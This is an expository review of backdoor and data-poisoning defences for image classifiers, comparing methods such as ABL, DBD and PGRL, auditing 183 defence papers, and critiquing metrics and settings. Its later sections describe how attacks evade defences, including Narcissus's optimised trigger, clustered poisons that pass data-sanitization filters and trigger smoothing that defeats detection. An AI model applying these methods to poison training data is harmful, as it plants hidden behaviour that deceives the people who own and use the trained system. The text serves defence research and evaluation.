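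Attack success under DBD mostly rises with the poisoning rate, so a higher rate does not help every defence. Wu and colleagues explain that a filter is likely to miss more poisoned images when there are more to find. On CIFAR-10, a filter that catches 99% of them misses 50 at a rate of 10%, but only two or three at 0.5%. For repair methods that train a finished network further on clean images, attack success typically rises with the rate and then drops sharply. A defence therefore needs testing across the whole range, since it may be weakest at a low, middle or high rate.

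### Strong and weak backdoors on two datasets

Guo and colleagues compared eight existing defences with their own at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their Pattern attack puts a visible pattern in the corner of the image and changes the label. AdapBlend also changes labels, but adds cover samples, which are images that contain the trigger but keep their correct label. These give the network conflicting evidence about the trigger, so it learns the backdoor more slowly. Freq is a clean-label attack that uses fine-grained noise.

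The table gives the attack success rate without a defence and the share of poisoned images that each method flagged. PGRL is Guo and colleagues' method.

| Dataset, attack and rate | Attack success, undefended | Flagged by ABL | Flagged by DBD | Flagged by PGRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Pattern, 5% | 100% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, Pattern, 0.3% | 99% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, AdapBlend, 5% | 82% | 0% | 97% | 96% |
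| CIFAR-10, AdapBlend, 0.3% | 51% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, Freq, 5% | 99% | 93% | 30% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, Freq, 0.3% | 70% | 1% | 64% | 93% |
| ImageNette, Pattern, 5% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| ImageNette, Pattern, 0.3% | 99% | 43% | 98% | 100% |
| ImageNette, AdapBlend, 5% | 87% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNette, AdapBlend, 0.3% | 42% | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| ImageNette, Freq, 5% | 95% | 99% | 68% | 96% |
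| ImageNette, Freq, 0.3% | 93% | 0% | 11% | 97% |

Reducing the poison from 2,500 images to 150 barely weakens the Pattern attack on CIFAR-10, but the share of poisoned images that ABL flags falls from 95% to 2%. ABL isolates 5% of the data in this test, so flagging images at random would find about 5% of the poisoned ones. AdapBlend evades ABL even at the higher poisoning rate, so how fast the network learns the backdoor matters more than the rate.

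DBD always flags about half the dataset, so flagging images at random would catch about 50% of the poisoned ones. It finds nearly all the poisoned images in the label-changing attacks at both rates. It does worse than chance against Freq in two of the four cases, as expected from the argument about clean-label attacks.

PGRL combines two checks, one for weak backdoors and one for strong ones. It needs ten images per class that the defender knows to be clean, and starts by training on them for five epochs. It averages the features of these images in each class to get a prototype. The first check compares each training image with the prototypes and uses the image only if it matches the prototype of its labelled class. This works when the network has learned the ordinary classes before the backdoor. The second check gives each image a weight between −1 and 1, depending on how close its features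 are to those of clean images in its labelled class. The network unlearns images with negative weights, which works when a strong backdoor has separated the poisoned images from the rest.

Neither check is enough by itself. On CIFAR-10, the first check flags 98% of AdapBlend's poisoned images at a 5% poisoning rate but only 1% of Pattern's. The second flags 98% of Pattern's at 5% but only 7% of AdapBlend's at 0.3%. Guo and colleagues report that using both checks keeps clean accuracy above 90% and attack success below 2% in every case. Training took 4.4 hours, compared with 3.8 for ordinary training, 4.6 for ABL and 9.2 for DBD.

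PGRL has an advantage over ABL and DBD in this comparison because it receives clean images and they don't. ESTI, another defence, also receives clean images. It found all of Pattern's poisoned images on CIFAR-10 at a 0.3% poisoning rate, but none on ImageNette, so clean images alone don't explain PGRL's results. Guo and colleagues chose PGRL's settings using the Pattern attack at 5%, but the method also worked on attacks they hadn't used for tuning. They report no results for an attack designed to defeat PGRL. An attacker could try to make a backdoor that is too strong for the first check and too weak for the second.

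### What defences cost under-represented groups

A defence that removes outliers can also remove rare but legitimate examples. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with EPIc, a training-time defence that repeatedly discards examples whose gradients are isolated from the others. The task was to classify CelebA photographs of faces as blond or not blond. Blond men made up 0.9% of the training photographs, and a backdoor attack poisoned another 1%.

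Preventing EPIc from discarding any photographs of blond men raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 40.5% to 54.8%, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 94.0% to 93.9%. The attack succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against either version, so discarding those photographs added almost no security.

Overall accuracy misses this cost because the group is so small. If blond men are also 0.9% of the test photographs, a fall of 14.3 points in their accuracy lowers the total by only

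0.009 × 14.3 ≈ 0.13 points,

which a tiny improvement elsewhere can cancel. BackdoorBench's clean accuracy would miss it in the same way. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the corresponding fall under a backdoor attack was 3.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance with three runs.

Protecting under-represented groups can also strengthen a backdoor attack. Just Train Twice, a method for protecting such groups, trains one network briefly, then trains a second with many copies of each example the first got wrong. On CelebA, it copied 96.7% of the images of blond men, but also 99.9% of the poisoned images, and the backdoor then succeeded 97.7% of the time. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues excluded the poisoned images from copying, the backdoor succeeded 0.3% of the time, with almost the same accuracy on the worst group. Combining a poisoning defence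 with a group-protection method did not solve both problems. A defence strict enough to stop the attack removed too many minority examples, and a milder one left enough poison for the group-protection method to amplify.

ABL should do less harm to rare groups because it flags examples that are easy to learn, but weak backdoors evade it. DBD is more likely to affect rare groups because it removes the labels, but not the images, of examples with high losses. PGRL's effect on a rare group depends on whether its few clean images include that group. About 6% of the blond people in CelebA are men, so ten randomly chosen photographs of blond people would include no men about 54% of the time. PGRL might then treat blond men as outliers and unlearn them. Guo and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their tests could not reveal this risk.

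## An audit of 183 papers on backdoor defences

Abad and colleagues read 183 papers on backdoor defences to find out what researchers usually test and report. They then ran some of these defences under the same conditions on three datasets.

### What the papers tested

The papers date from 2018 to 2025, and all but two appeared at nine leading conferences on AI or computer security. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. (Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that 73% used only MNIST or CIFAR-10, but this much stronger claim fits less well with their finding that most papers used three datasets.) BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, were the most common attacks. ABL, from 2021, was the newest of the five defences that papers most often used for comparison.

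About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Only about 5% of the papers reported run time, so a reader usually can't tell whether a defence is fast enough to be practical.

Fewer papers reported clean accuracy than attack success. At AI conferences, about 65% reported attack success and 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were 80% and 39%, so at least 41% of those papers gave an attack success rate without clean accuracy. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since a defence that only flags suspicious models doesn't change their accuracy. The omission is serious for a training-time defence, because it can hide a network that performs badly on clean data.

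### Training-time defences on CIFAR-100

Abad and colleagues completed 2,798 successful runs on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The poisoning rate was 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20%. Three of the five attacks, BadNets, Blended and WaNet, are also in BackdoorBench. The fourth is AdvDoor, whose trigger is an adversarial perturbation that works on any image. The fifth is Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

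The paper gives the number of defences as 15 in some places and 16 in others. Six of them act during training. One is ABL, which is also in BackdoorBench. The other five work as follows:

- Spectral Signatures removes images whose internal features look like outliers.
- Trap and Replace lures the backdoor into a part of the network that the defender then replaces.
- PDB plants a backdoor of the defender's own to counteract the attacker's.
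- CBD tries to learn features that the trigger does not influence.
- Reback inspects the training images while training is under way.

The table shows their clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 at each poisoning rate, averaged over networks and attacks.

| Defence | No poison | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 79.9% | 70.0% | 64.0% | 53.1% | 17.9% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 64.6% | 64.8% | 62.2% | 60.5% |
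| Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 53.6% | 57.9% | 55.0% | 46.5% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 55.2% | 55.2% | 53.3% | 48.4% |
| CBD | 44.1% | 48.0% | 59.9% | 46.4% | 40.6% |
| Reback | 28.9% | 38.8% | 34.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |

The four networks average 79.9% accuracy when trained on clean data without a defence. ABL doesn't lower this average, but PDB lowers it by about 8 points, Spectral Signatures by 11, Trap and Replace by 25, CBD by 36 and Reback by 51. A defender who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned has to accept this loss every time.

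ABL has the highest accuracy of the six on clean data, but its advantage disappears as the poisoning rate rises, and at 20% it has the lowest. The attacks explain only a small part of this, because the average accuracy under BadNets, Blended and WaNet without a defence is still between 70% and 75%.

CBD and Reback are more accurate at every poisoning rate up to 5% than with no poison. Poisoning shouldn't improve accuracy, so these gaps probably come from chance variation or from leaving failed runs out of the averages.

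### Attack success at different poisoning rates

The next table gives the average attack success rate on CIFAR-100 for four of the defences.

| Defence | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% |
| CBD | 30.4% | 46.0% | 13.2% | 37.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |

Attack success rises steadily with the poisoning rate only against Spectral Signatures. Wu and colleagues found this steady rise for defences that filter out poisoned examples. Against Reback, attack success falls from 38.4% at the lowest rate to 13.3% at the highest.

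These averages don't cover the same attacks at every rate, because Abad and colleagues ran Narcissus only at the low ones. This could explain most of the apparent improvement in PDB. Suppose the other four attacks succeed against PDB 22% of the time at every rate, and Narcissus succeeds 69% of the time, its average without a defence. The average over five attacks is then

(4 × 22 + 69) / 5 ≈ 31%,

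and it drops to 22% once Narcissus is left out, even though PDB works no better than before.

The same explanation doesn't work for the other two defences. Narcissus succeeds only about 22% of the time against Trap and Replace, so leaving it out hardly changes the average. Most of Trap and Replace's improvement also comes between 0.5% and 1%, where all five attacks are included. CBD jumps from 13.2% to 37.8% between two rates, and Narcissus is left out at both.

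It is also hard to tell how much each defence helped at a given rate, because the published results without a defence are averages over all the rates. On CIFAR-100, these averages range from 43% for WaNet to 99% for AdvDoor.

### The limit on clean-label attacks

Narcissus is missing at the higher rates because, as in BackdoorBench, a clean-label attacker with one target class can run out of images. If the class has n_t of the n training images, the poisoning rate can't exceed

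n_t / n,

which is 1/K for K classes of equal size. Altering the whole class therefore poisons 10% of CIFAR-10, 1% of CIFAR-100, 0.5% of Tiny-ImageNet and about 0.1% of ImageNet-1K. BadNets changes labels and so has no such limit. At 5% on CIFAR-100, a comparison of the two kinds of attack at equal rates is impossible.

Below the limit, the poisoned share of the class still differs between datasets, as in the Maryland benchmark. A rate of 0.5% is 5% of the target class on CIFAR-10, half of it on CIFAR-100 and all of it on Tiny-ImageNet. If the whole class carries the trigger, the network may fail to recognise clean images of that class, as apparently happened with LC and SIG in BackdoorBench. On CIFAR-100, this would lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. For this reason, *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) recommends reporting clean accuracy on the target class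 separately.

Narcissus itself needs far fewer images. Most clean-label backdoors use an arbitrary trigger, and the network tends to ignore it because the images already show the target class. Zeng and colleagues instead optimise the trigger δ to minimise the total loss over the attacker's images of the target class t:

sum over x of loss( f(x + δ), t ),

where f is a stand-in network. The result is a pattern that makes any image look more like the target class. At test time, the attacker adds the pattern at three times its training strength. With only 25 poisoned images, or 0.05% of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time. At the same rate, BadNets succeeded 88.1% of the time when the attacker changed the labels, but only 2.6% when the attacker poisoned the target class and left its labels alone.

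Using the same poisoning rate for every attack, even where possible, therefore doesn't make the attacks equally strong. It would be better to choose each attack's rate so that all of them succeed about equally often when there is no defence.

In the experiments of Abad and colleagues, Narcissus succeeds less than 2% of the time on both MNIST and ImageNet-1K without a defence. AdvDoor succeeds less than 6% of the time on MNIST and less than 0.1% on ImageNet-1K. Only the other three of the five attacks are useful for testing a defence on those two datasets, and all three change the labels.

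### Default settings or equal tuning

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its official code. They consider this the only fair and realistic option, but acknowledge that it probably understates how well several defences perform.

The rule makes sense because, like BackdoorBench's fixed settings, it reflects the position of a defender who doesn't know the attack. It also prevents experimenters from putting more work into a method they favour.

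However, it can penalise a defence on datasets unlike those its inventors used. Reback's accuracy on ImageNet-1K is 0.1%, the same as guessing, at every poisoning rate, including zero. A defender would easily notice this failure on ordinary images, even with noisy validation labels, and would try other settings.

The results for Metasift, which selects clean data before training, also suggest a problem with settings. On ImageNet-1K, it keeps accuracy at about 71% and attack success at 1.4% or less, better than any other defence tested. On CIFAR-100 without poison, its accuracy is only 12.6%. It seems unlikely that the method suits 1,000 classes but not 100, so the default settings or the code are a more likely cause.

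The alternative is to tune every defence with the same effort, which Abad and colleagues accept in their guidelines for researchers who do tune. Tuning for clean accuracy alone works poorly because it favours settings that make a defence do nothing. Measuring attack success requires a known attack, and a defence tuned on one attack may fail against others. It would be fairest to tune every defence on one attack and test it on the rest, as Guo and colleagues did for their own method, PGRL.

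The undefended network needs the same treatment, because ordinary training settings also affect backdoors. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) studies federated learning, in which many participants train one model without pooling their data. Backdoors succeeded less often when the honest participants used a higher learning rate. A defence that uses a higher learning rate could therefore get credit for protection that the learning rate alone could have provided.

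Default settings are the right choice for finding out what will happen if someone downloads a defence and runs it. They are a poor basis for deciding which idea is best, particularly on a dataset that the inventors never used. Tuning every defence equally would be better for that comparison, but trying just five settings for every run would have increased the computation from 170 days to 850.

### A score for consistency across datasets

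Abad and colleagues also measure how much a defence's results depend on the dataset, using the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). Take one experiment, meaning one combination of conditions such as attack, network and poisoning rate. Let A_i be the attack success rate on dataset i, and let μ be the average over all D datasets. The experiment's score is

(1/D) · Σ_i |A_i − μ|,

and the defence's MADS is the average of this over all experiments. A low score means that attack success is similar on every dataset.

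Without a defence, BadNets succeeds about 100% of the time on MNIST, 98% on CIFAR-100 and 81% on ImageNet-1K. The average is 93%, the three rates differ from it by 7, 5 and 12 points, and the score is 24/3 = 8. A defence that stopped BadNets completely on MNIST and CIFAR-100 but did nothing on ImageNet-1K would reduce the success rates to 0%, 0% and 81%. The average would be 27%, the differences 27, 27 and 54 points, and the score 108/3 = 36, so this useful defence would look much worse than no defence.

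A defence that ruins every model can score even better. If the network always predicts the same non-target class, attack success is 0% on all three datasets, which gives the best possible score of 0.

In the experiments, the three defences with scores nearest zero were Trap and Replace, PDB and I-BAU, which repairs a trained model. On ImageNet-1K, accuracy was only 1% to 2% with I-BAU and averaged between 12% and 15% with Trap and Replace, compared with about 69% for undefended networks. PDB produced no usable result there. Abad and colleagues point out these failures themselves, but the score doesn't reflect them. The defence effectiveness rate that Wu and colleagues use does subtract lost accuracy, though it doesn't measure consistency.

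Ruined models can also raise the attack success rate. On ImageNet-1K with no poison, and so no backdoor, Reback had an average attack success rate of 62.5% and NAD, another repair method, had 50.0%. Both defences had an accuracy of 0.1%. As with the ruined VGG-19 networks in BackdoorBench, each network probably gave every image the same label, so its attack success rate would be 100% if that label was the target class and 0% otherwise. If five of eight such networks gave the target label, the average would be 62.5%.

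### Ten repeated runs and 170 days of computation

Abad and colleagues measured chance variation by running each defence ten times in one setting, a BadNets attack with a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. They report the results in a plot, without standard deviations.

This matters for the uneven results in the main experiments. Suppose that a single run either stops a backdoor completely or fails completely, and that CBD's averages at 5% and 20% each cover 16 runs, one for each of four attacks on four networks. With an overall success rate of about 25%, each average has a standard error of up to

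√(0.25 × 0.75 / 16) ≈ 11 points,

and the difference between the two has one of up to 15 points. CBD's jump of 24.6 points could then be chance. The rise of 54 points against Spectral Signatures is too large for that.

Accuracy varies even without a defence. On ImageNet-1K, the ResNet-18 reaches 57.7% accuracy when trained on clean data but 63.8% to 65.2% when trained on data poisoned by the five attacks. Either results vary greatly between runs or the clean network was trained under different conditions. A six-point gain would seem impressive if a defence were credited with it, but a gain of that size may not show that the defence helped.

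The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, or about an hour and a half each on average, so repeating them all ten times would take more than 1,700 days. Failed runs and preparation took additional time, and the whole study used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. On ImageNet-1K, several runs exceeded their time limit of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using over 300 gigabytes of memory. PDB, the most accurate of the six training-time defences on poisoned CIFAR-100, was among those that didn't finish within 10 hours.

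Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results so that researchers don't have to rerun the same older defences for every paper. The list would save computation, but it would also preserve any mistakes in settings, such as those that may have ruined Reback's results on ImageNet-1K.

### When attackers know the defence

None of the five attacks in these experiments was designed to beat a particular defence. An earlier case shows how much difference that can make. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied five ways to clean a dataset before training. Each discards the 5% of every class that looks most unusual, as judged by one of these measures:

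- distance from the class average
- distance from the class average along the line that joins the two classes
- loss under a model trained on all the data
- poor fit to the main directions in which the data vary
- distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour

All the existing attacks they tried failed against these defences. They then designed three new attacks, which add poisoned examples amounting to 3% of the clean data. Test error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron, a set of emails for spam detection, and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews. The new attacks worked against each of the five defences.

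The attacks rely on two ideas. The first is to put the poisons close together. A single strange example is far from its neighbours, but strange examples in a tight group are close to one another, so the nearest-neighbour rule accepts them. Grouping also increases the poisons' combined effect on training, so the model fits them better and their loss falls. Koh and colleagues prove that this concentration need not weaken the attack. For a two-class support vector machine, if the region the defence accepts is fixed and convex for each class, copies of two points can do anything that a more varied set of poisons could.

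The second idea deals with the two rules based on class averages, which a small group of poisons can barely shift. The attacker treats the limits of the accepted region as constraints and searches inside it for the most harmful points, so the poisons pass the filter.

These were binary linear classifiers, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. The results also varied between datasets. One of the new attacks hardly affected a classifier that distinguished the digits 1 and 7, which is consistent with an earlier proof that two of the defences protect that dataset against small amounts of poison.

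Adaptive attacks also work on deep networks. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) targets defences that rely on poisoned and clean images having clearly different internal features. With 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, Spectral Signatures removed 53.8% to 98.0% of them for six standard attacks, but only 13.3% and 10.0% for two adaptive attacks.

A simple change to an attack can be enough to evade a defence. Zeng and colleagues found that a defence could detect Narcissus by looking for unnaturally fine detail. They then smoothed the trigger with a low-pass filter while optimising it, and the defence no longer worked reliably. Testing only against the original trigger would have made the defence look successful.
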